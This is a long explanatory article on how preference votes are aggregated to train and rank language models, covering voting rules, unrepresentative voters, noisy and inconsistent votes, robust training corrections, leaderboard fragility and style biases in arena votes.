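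The ranges also helped with safety. The researchers looked at pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed votes scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Using another version of the new method and scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This works when caution is the right response to a conflict, but on a question of taste it would steer the model towards answers that nobody dislikes.

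### Unanimous votes that training reverses

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward function can give any answer any score. A real reward model has less freedom, because all answers share the same weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of the text by a weight and adds up the results. The paper checks whether methods of fitting such a reward meet two requirements. Under Pareto optimality, if all voters prefer one answer to another, it must get the higher score. Under pairwise majority consistency, if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitting method must return that ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting fails both requirements, even if every voter supplies a complete ranking.

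The two features in their counterexample could be called detail and warmth. Answer a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has none. Two thirds of voters like both qualities, but warmth far more, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The others dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. The best fit puts b exactly halfway between a and c, which is possible only if warmth has zero weight, and it gives detail a weight of about 0.47.

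If we now add a near-copy of c with slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, everybody prefers it to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the fitted reward rises with detail and doesn't depend on warmth, so it is lower for the copy. Adding votes on the copy barely changes the weights, because the two answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss.

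Bradley–Terry fitting would respect the unanimous vote if scores were unrestricted, but merely making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct similar failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. They also show that a linear reward does respect unanimous preferences if the differences between paired answers have equal length and point in all directions equally often. No real voting data meets this condition, but a developer could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting pairs.

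Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is a good requirement. With two camps of voters, it makes the reward switch entirely from one camp's preferences to the other's when the first camp's share falls from 51% to 49%, though a compromise might be better. They also point out that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of voters grows. Reversing a unanimous vote is therefore a more practical worry when the votes come from a few written principles than when they come from thousands of strangers.

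More detailed features can also add error. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can express, and it tends to grow, because richer features separate answers that voters rank in a cycle. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, the votes imply that each answer's score leads the next by 0.69. These leads add up to 2.08, but the differences between real scores around a cycle must add up to zero. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail, so a larger reward model may fit the public's votes less well than a medium-sized one.

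Ge and colleagues propose a replacement that meets both of their requirements. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority. First place goes to the answer with the highest count among those the reward function can rank first, and the remaining places are filled the same way, without ever reversing a unanimous preference. The method requires only the majority winner of each pair and a record of where voters were unanimous. On an arena, where most pairs get one vote, a developer would have to estimate even these. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing training methods.

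### Lotteries instead of scores

A more radical proposal is to drop the single score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries, a voting rule that gives each option a probability. The rule can be explained as a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins points from the other equal to the difference in votes. A player who chooses at random with the maximal lottery's probabilities cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In the five-voter example, the lottery picks B with certainty. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the game is the same as rock, paper, scissors, so each colour gets a probability of one third.

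The rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Adding near-copies of an option does not help or harm its rivals, and the rule satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence condition. A computer can find the lottery quickly when the list of options is short, but not when the options are all the texts a language model might write.

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a language model to approximate the maximal lottery. The developer first trains a separate model to compare two answers and predict which one people would choose. Because this model doesn't score answers individually, it can represent a cycle. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that beat those of an opponent, which may be a copy of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal end point of this training is the maximal lottery, provided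 that voters who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

In their experiments, a method from this family moved Gemma to B in the five-voter case, whether or not the data included G. With cyclic votes, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green for no good reason. The test confirms the theory but is only weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because it involved one prompt, three possible words and no human voters. On welfare, Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning reaches the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee, about half of k for large k, and still does so when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

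The drawbacks are practical as well as political. Ranking eight candidate answers takes eight scores from a reward model, but 28 comparisons from a model that judges pairs. Training against an opponent is also more complicated than raising a fixed score. When voters' preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same question can get different answers by chance. That may be fair for a question about favourite colours, but users who want advice may object to it.

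Nash learning does not protect minorities in general either. Liu and colleagues show that it mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. With only two answers, the model therefore always gives the one the majority prefers, however narrow that majority is, as in RLHF without a penalty. A developer who wants the minority's view to appear in proportion to its support needs a different rule, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to provide.

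### A defence of the Borda winner

R's victory in the five-voter example is also defensible. R is the first choice of two voters and the second choice of the other three, while B is the last choice of two. A company that serves all five with one model might reasonably choose the colour that nobody ranks last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, notes both this tendency to favour consensus candidates and the rule's failure to find Condorcet winners. For a general assistant, an answer that most people find acceptable may well be better than one that 60% love and 40% hate.

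The defence works only if the list of options is fair. Every voter ranks G directly below R, so voting theorists would call G a clone of R. Without G, B wins the Borda count, because R loses the extra points it earned from being ranked above G. Sampling several answers from one language model tends to produce such near-copies, so an answer can look broadly acceptable just because the developer drew many weaker variants of it. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Procaccia and colleagues (2025) found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss that removes the effect of clones. Clones and rankings also give voters an opportunity to vote insincerely.

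### Who turns up to vote

Even a perfect aggregation rule would reflect only the people who vote. Suppose that 30% of the public are programmers, and that terse answers are preferred by 80% of programmers and 30% of everyone else. Terse answers then have the support of 45% of the public. If programmers cast 70% of the votes in an arena, terse answers get 65% of the votes there. Another million votes from the same mix of people would make the 65% figure more precise but would not move it toward 45%.

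An early attempt to turn public votes into a decision rule had the same weakness. The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers opened in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) used about 18 million of these choices from 1.3 million people. It fitted a separate model to each voter, with weights for features such as the number and kind of people at risk, and then averaged the weights into one model of the whole electorate. The combined model can rank the outcomes of dilemmas that no visitor saw.

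Fitting each voter first, instead of pooling all the votes, prevents people who made many choices from counting more than those who made few. It also preserves the disagreement between voters until the averaging step removes it. After that, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because under Noothigattu and colleagues' assumptions a family of rules, including Borda, picks the outcome with the highest average score. They presented the system as a proof of concept, not as software for real cars. Ge and colleagues cite it as a precedent for learning each voter's full ranking from a few comparisons and then holding the vote.

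The site had many voters, but they were not representative of the public. Awad and colleagues (2018), who analysed the site's data in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, acknowledged that the visitors had selected themselves, and many were young, male and university-educated. They also found that countries differed, for instance in how strongly people favoured sparing the young over the old. A single averaged model hides those differences and gives more weight to the countries where the site was popular.

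The alternative is to choose the voters. A random sample of 1,000 people measures an even split to within about three percentage points, but self-selected votes can't guarantee that accuracy, however many there are. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, what rules an AI model should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how the team turned the results into written principles and trained a model on them. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

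The panel still needed a voting rule, so the organisers sorted participants into opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36, while one with 65% in both scores 0.42, although average support is 65% for both statements if the groups are equal in size. The rule is designed to favour common ground, which Borda does only by accident. A principle that matters greatly to one group can therefore drop out because the other group objects.

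OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025, but compared the public's judgements with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked model answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI reported broad agreement between their rankings and the Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and declined others, so the panel was advisory. Public votes used directly as a reward affect the model more immediately, even though nobody chose the voters.

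Sampling voters better does not help much if the answers they choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. When all the candidate answers reflect similar values, voters who hold other values cannot express them, and a model trained on the votes cannot learn them. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers, and used this method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries. An arena that draws its two answers from different companies' models still has this problem if those models were trained to sound alike.

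## What can be learned from careless and mistaken votes

Votes can conflict because voters have different needs or tastes, but also because some voters clicked the wrong button, skimmed one of the answers or misread the question. Developers can tolerate many such mistakes if they are random, because a large crowd can be much more accurate than any of its members.

### How a crowd can outperform its members

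The 1785 essay in which Condorcet described voting cycles also contains what scholars now call his jury theorem. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter picks it 55% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three such voters is right 57% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, 99.9%. The majority of 101 is wrong only if at least 51 people err on the same question, and chance alone is less likely to make more than half the voters wrong as the crowd grows.

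Majority voting reduces accuracy when voters are wrong more often than right. If each of 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does even worse. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore depends on voters being better than chance. The votes alone cannot establish this, because a 55–45 split looks the same whether the 55% are right or share a misconception.

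Independence between voters matters just as much. If 100 people copy the first voter, the 101 votes contain one opinion, and the majority is right only as often as that voter, which is 55% of the time.

Many prompts have no correct answer, but the theorem still applies if "right" means voting for the answer that most of the public would choose. When the public splits 55 to 45, a randomly drawn person is right 55% of the time. Arena visitors are not a random draw from the public, so this figure does not carry over to them.

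### The price of random errors

The simplest model of carelessness assumes that every vote has the same chance ε (epsilon) of landing on the wrong side. If an answer would win a share p of error-free votes, it keeps p(1 − ε) of them and gains (1 − p)ε from people who meant to vote for its rival. The developer therefore observes

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε.

At ε = 0.2, a true win rate of 70% becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 62%. The better answer still wins most votes, but its score lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, or from 147 to 85 points on the arena scale.

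A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. The margin of error on a vote share is roughly 1/√n for n votes, so 25 votes are enough to show that a 70% win rate is above half, but a 62% win rate takes 69. In general, if a fraction ε of votes are flipped by mistake, the number of votes needed is multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 here (ε = 0.2).

| Flip rate ε | Observed win rate (true rate 70%) | Lead in rating points | Votes needed, relative to no errors |
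|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 147 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 115 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 85 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 56 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 28 | 25 |

If half the votes go to the wrong side (ε = 0.5), they contain no information, and if more than half do, the wrong answer wins. A visitor who clicks at random picks the wrong side half the time, so if 10% of votes are random, ε is 0.05 and the developer needs about a quarter more votes.

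Popular websites can mostly collect enough votes to make up for these errors. If a fifth of Arena's 82 million votes were flipped, they would still hold about as much information as 30 million clean ones. The trained model may also hardly differ, because training amplifies whatever lead remains. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a true win rate of 70%, training with a penalty of β = 0.1 would make that answer 99.98% of outputs with perfect votes and 99.3% with the noisy ones.

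All this depends on the flip rate being the same everywhere. Suppose model A beats model C in 80% of error-free votes and model B beats C in 70%. If A's prompts are long legal questions on which voters err 30% of the time, and B's are short questions on which they err 5% of the time, the observed win rates are 62% for A and 68% for B. The weaker model looks stronger, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

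### How good public votes are

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) sorts poor votes by cause. Apathetic votes come from people who have no reason to take care and may click at random. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best on a question with no clear winner. Adversarial votes come from people who want to promote a particular model, and they require different defences from the other two kinds.

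To test the effect of apathetic voting, Zhao and colleagues treated about 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes as accurate and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. Uniform noise pulls all scores closer together without favouring any model, so most of this movement probably came from chance in which votes were replaced, especially since the three models together appear in less than 10% of the data. The simulation suggests that ranks in the middle of a leaderboard can shift easily, but it doesn't measure how common careless voting is, and Zhao and colleagues say that nobody can currently estimate the share of apathetic visitors.

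Arbitrary votes are easier to study. The same researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates with an interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and asked them to judge two models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students hardly agreed, even on separate criteria such as reasoning and organisation. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Agreement was low even when one model was clearly stronger overall, as with GPT-4o against GPT-3.5.

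A site that discards votes because they disagree with other votes would discard many careful ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are not noise, because an even split on an open question is evidence that the two models answer it about equally well.

The most direct check on real visitors' votes comes from Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues had three experts judge 100 conversations from that section. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitor's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Hired raters do not clearly do better. Those in the dataset used by Slocum and colleagues agreed with each other 63% of the time, though on different material.

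The error rate implied by 68% agreement depends on how accurate the experts were. If the experts never erred, 32% of visitors' votes were wrong, and a developer would need nearly eight times as many votes as with perfect voters. If experts and visitors erred equally often and independently, each was right 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to ε = 0.2 in the example above. With only 100 conversations, the 68% could be off by about nine points in either direction. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the visitor knows what he wanted from his prompt, so an expert who disagrees may be wrong. The check still rules out mostly random clicking, which was its purpose.

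Rewards can make the votes worse. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a Basque arena where about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in 14 days. The organisers offered prizes for activity, which attracted more participants but also some who voted dishonestly, as fast as they could, to win. The organisers looked for such users with simple automatic rules and manual review, and banned them. Requiring participants to register before voting gave the organisers an advantage over most public sites.

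### People who contradict themselves

When voters disagree with experts, the cause may be error or a difference in taste. Comparing one person's scores for similar items partly avoids this ambiguity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two research datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, when one person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where annotators scored how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36%, although the paired prompts were less alike.

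Some of the contradictions are extreme. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the figure doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Such a reply can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

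These errors matter more than random flips because they skew the average in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If the consistent annotators are the better judges, extra votes from the same mix of annotators would not correct the average.

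That condition may not hold. Part of the link may be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to contradict himself. The comparison of wordings also uses only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Their annotators were also recruited and gave scores, while public voters usually pick the better of two answers, which the researchers accept is sometimes easier. Someone with no fixed idea of what score a greeting deserves may still reliably prefer a polite one to a rude one.

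Their results suggest that an arena could easily check for random errors by occasionally showing visitors a pair they have already judged. If each vote has an independent 20% chance of error (ε = 0.2), visitors will repeat their choice 68% of the time. The test would not detect a shared prejudice, because people would make the same biased choice both times.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

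If some voters are much better than others, a developer would like to give the better voters' votes more weight. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 that this is possible without knowing any of the right answers. They were working with medical records in which several clinicians had noted different answers for the same patient. Their method works because accurate people tend to agree with one another, while careless people agree with everyone at close to the rate of chance.

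Three voters are enough to show why it works. Suppose each judges many two-way questions, errs independently, and is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Define a voter's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that random clicking has skill 0 and perfection has skill 1. For any two voters,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = skill of one × skill of the other.

If Ana and Bob agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Bob and Carla on 56%, the products of each pair's skills are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. By the same method, Bob is right 80% of the time and Carla 60%.

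The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which is 2.20 for Ana, 1.39 for Bob and 0.41 for Carla. Ana's vote therefore outweighs the other two combined. Following her alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority of the three.

When there are more voters and some votes are missing, Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each voter's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to reweight the votes and recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The full version also lets a voter's error rates depend on the true answer, so it can correct for a voter who habitually picks the answer on the left.

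Karger, Oh and Shah proved in *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) how much such weighting can reduce the number of votes needed. They measured a crowd's reliability by q, the average of its members' squared skills. If 20% of voters are always right and the rest click at random, q is 0.2. The number of votes per question required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/q with their method and to 1/q² with simple majorities. For this crowd, 1/q is 5 and 1/q² is 25. If only 5% of voters are reliable, the values are 20 and 400. Even someone who knew every voter's reliability in advance could improve on their method by no more than a constant factor.

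The guarantee requires voters to be better than chance on average, because voters who are usually wrong agree with each other in the same pattern as voters who are usually right. Their votes must also overlap enough. If each question gets l votes and each voter answers r questions, (l − 1) × (r − 1) × q² must be greater than 1. At q = 0.2, six votes per question and seven questions per voter would be enough.

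Arenas fall far short of this. Most pairs get a single vote, so l is 1 and the product is zero. Search Arena's 12,652 votes came from a dataset with 11,650 users, or about one vote each. Even in the Basque arena, where people cast nearly eight votes on average, they voted on their own prompts.

A developer can create some overlap by treating each vote as a comparison of two models rather than two particular answers. Chen, Bennett and colleagues did something similar in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), giving each voter a flip rate in the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for apathetic users by comparing the model rankings that their votes imply, since people agree more about models than about single answers. Both approaches need regular voters whom the site can recognise between visits.

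Differences of taste are a more basic obstacle, because these estimators assume that every question has one right answer and count disagreement as error. A visitor who sincerely prefers terse replies on a site where most people like long ones will get a low reliability score and lose influence. Reliability weights would therefore tend to strengthen the majority's tastes if applied to all public prompts. They are much safer on questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic.

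### Training that allows for wrong votes

Another approach leaves the voters alone and changes the training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same random flips as above and correct the loss for them:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε).

L is the ordinary loss for the vote as recorded, and L′ is the loss if the vote had gone the other way. In the earlier example, where an answer has a 64% chance of winning, the ordinary loss is 0.45 for a vote in its favour and 1.02 for a vote against it. At ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are 0.25 and 1.21. If the voter meant to choose that answer, the vote is recorded in its favour 80% of the time and against it 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.45, exactly the loss for an error-free vote.

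Conservative DPO, an older remedy, adds ε × L′ where robust DPO subtracts it, and omits the division. This keeps the model from becoming too certain but moves the result further from the true preference rate. If errors have lowered a rate of 70% to 62%, conservative DPO at ε = 0.2 trains the model toward 57%, while robust DPO trains it toward the original 70%.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that flipped votes multiply their bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of votes needed grows by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for counting votes. The correction removes the bias but cannot recover the lost information. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues propose trying several values and keeping the one that works best on votes held back from training.

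In a test of the method, GPT-2 Large, a small older model, completed film reviews, and an automatic sentiment classifier judged which completion was more positive. Only pairs with a clear winner were kept, and 40% of the votes were then reversed at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's average positivity was 0.99 with clean votes. With the flipped votes, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. Applying the correction to the reward model in RLHF raised the average on the same task from 0.78 to 0.94.

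The recovery is impressive, but the test suited the method because the flips were random, their rate was known and every pair had a right answer. Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the answers people had chosen rose by 51% over its starting level with robust DPO and by 46% with ordinary DPO.

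Robust DPO also has the side effect that a vote keeps pushing the model after the model has learned to rank the two answers as the vote does. In ordinary DPO, that push fades. The correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to its strength, so it never fades to zero, whether the vote is correct or flipped. At ε = 0.4 the constant is 2, while the ordinary strength never exceeds 1. The wrong pushes cancel over many similar pairs, but they may not on an unusual pair with a single vote.

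Newer methods estimate the chance that each vote is an error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) ignores a vote when that chance is 50%, and above 50% can train the model towards the opposite choice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) only lowers the weight of suspect votes, because in its test on a language model, no more than half of the votes it flagged had really been flipped. It compared ordinary DPO and its weighted version with a model trained on the original votes. As the share of flipped votes rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against that model fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the weighted version's went from 53.4% to 55.1%. The weighted version may have beaten the model trained on the original votes because those votes contained errors too.

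Like reliability weights, these methods can mistake a minority opinion for a misclick, because either kind of vote conflicts with what the model has learned from all the others. Tests that flip votes at random cannot reveal this harm, because the experimenter knows that every flipped vote is wrong.

### Votes that follow earlier votes

None of these corrections helps much if voters influence each other. Arena visitors vote before seeing anyone else's choice, but forum readers see the running score and partly follow it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this effect in *Social Influence Bias: A Randomized Experiment* (2013). Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a social news site to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality could not explain the results.

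The first reader to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first reader of an untouched comment. The artificially upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes also led to more downvotes, but other readers offset them with upvotes, so the final scores were not significantly lower. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or technology.

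The site did not sort comments by score. Reddit usually shows popular comments higher up, where more people read them, so a lucky first vote could matter more there.

A 25% difference can reverse a training pair. If two comments would have ended at 40 and 45 points, an early upvote for the weaker one could lift it to 50 and make it the "preferred" answer. The Stanford dataset's rule on posting times removes the advantage of being early, but a comment can still benefit from a lucky first vote. The logarithmic scores that Askell and colleagues used for Stack Exchange give some protection, since a 25% increase adds only about a third of a level, which rounding often removes.

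Herding also makes vote totals look more certain than they are. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.1, then 101 votes estimate the average only as precisely as about nine independent ones. Adding more votes can never make them worth more than ten, so the gains that the jury theorem predicts from a larger crowd level off. A method that treats a score of 101 as 101 separate judgements will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

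### Two votes out of 57,477

Errors that cancel out on average can still decide a close contest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they could delete from a leaderboard to change its leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two changed the leader.

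GPT-4-0125-preview had been first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. The two votes were losses by the second-placed model to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. A Bradley–Terry fit gives such upsets a lot of weight, because a loss moves a model's score in proportion to the chance it had of winning. (One passage of the paper names the other model as the original leader, and a news summary attributes the two losses to the leader, but a leader cannot drop to second because someone deletes its own losses.)

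An AI judge rated both votes as out of line with what most users would prefer. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the senior author, said of such voters, "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". The voters may also have had good reasons, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

Careless votes are not needed to explain the result. Huang and colleagues found that deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changes the top team in a ranking of the American professional league, and game results contain no misclicks. The leader is easy to change whenever the top two are almost level. When the researchers deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they ranked models by confidence intervals, which allow for ties, changing the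 leader took 29 deletions. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, it took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes. However, MT-bench compares only six models, so the gaps between them may simply be wider.

Huang and colleagues tested rankings, where a tiny change in score can swap two models' places, so their result does not show that two votes can overturn a reward model trained on the same data. A reward model scores texts rather than models such as GPT-4, and the two odd votes would be two small corrections among 57,477. Voters also find the swapped models almost equally good, so even a reward that had their order wrong would make little difference to users.

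With a weak penalty, a small change in scores can still switch which of two answers the model usually gives, but only if voters like them about equally. The risk is greater for subjects that few visitors ask about. If only three comparisons in the data concern a rare disease, one misclick is a third of the direct evidence, and there may be little other relevant data to train the reward model on. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to delete the most influential votes, retrain the reward model and compare its scores on such subjects with the original scores.

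If a developer releases whichever finished model ranks first with voters, two careless or mistaken votes can decide which model the public gets. When the race is that close, though, the public would probably have been about as happy with the other model.

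## When the majority prefers the less accurate answer

Random mistakes shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it. But when voters make the same mistake, the worse answer can win, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Suppose visitors compare a plain, correct answer with a longer, more polished one that contains a factual error. 30% of visitors know the subject and choose the correct answer. The other 70% miss the error and judge by appearance, and three quarters of them choose the polished answer. The correct answer therefore gets 47.5% of the votes. Because this is less than half, the jury theorem implies that adding more such voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 voters, the majority picks the wrong answer about 69% of the time, and with 1,001, about 94% of the time.

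In the Bradley–Terry formula, if being correct adds 0.3 to an answer's score and looking plain subtracts 0.4, the answer's measured lead over a polished but incorrect one is −0.1, which means it gets 47.5% of the votes. More votes narrow the uncertainty around −0.1 but don't move the estimate towards 0.3. On an arena, the bias builds up across pairs because polished answers gain a little in each.

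The remedies for careless voting don't help here. Robust DPO assumes that errors affect both answers equally often. Giving more weight to voters who agree with others can even do harm, because in this example a visitor who knows the subject agrees with a randomly chosen voter 47.5% of the time, while one who goes by appearance agrees 51% of the time.

There is some direct evidence that people overlook factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed crowdworkers, experts and AI models a set of deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. People seem to judge better when they have the facts. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators saw relevant background material alongside each pair of answers. They rated 39 pairs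 equal, and in 41 of the other 57 (72%) they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different material, but it suggests that voters reward wrong answers mainly because they miss the errors, and less because they don't care about them.

### Length, formatting and vocabulary

The most detailed recent evidence on how an answer's appearance affects votes comes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. In 11% of these conversations the visitor kept chatting after voting, so the researchers removed the later text to measure only what the visitor had seen when voting. They then estimated how much each feature of an answer raised its odds of winning, after allowing for which models had written the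 two answers.

The table shows how the odds change when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other, a fairly ordinary difference between two answers. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within any 50-word stretch.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
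| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Longer answers contain more lists and more bold text, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effect of the others. For the same reason, the last column can't be taken as the exact effect of adding bold to an answer. Only the estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety were robust across versions of the analysis.

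Each effect is modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. But an answer one standard deviation ahead in all three of bold text, length and vocabulary variety would win about 58% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, a lead of 59 points on the arena scale. Votes still depend mostly on other factors. The formula fitted only 64% of the votes correctly, even when it included every feature and both models' identities.

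Among answers of below-average length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% among longer answers. The effect of bold text fell from 15.8% to 3.1% in conversations of several turns. Visitors who have seen a model handle a follow-up question may rely less on first impressions, but visitors also chose whether to continue, so longer conversations may differ from shorter ones in other ways. The effect of bold was largest on politics and law and smaller on education, although the estimates for individual subjects are rough.

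Search Arena's votes show a similar preference for length, but it is less than half as strong for simple factual questions, where a long answer has little to add. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable preference for longer answers among 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions on another platform, SciArena.

Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors may also give too much weight to the opening of an answer and mistake a fast reply for a better one. The data company Scale AI runs an arena that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

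### Citations that support nothing

Search Arena's votes suggest that citations, which ought to help readers check an answer, often make an unchecked answer look trustworthy. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing more sources won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209, or 23% higher odds per unit of the difference in citations. They normalised this difference in a different way from the French study, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

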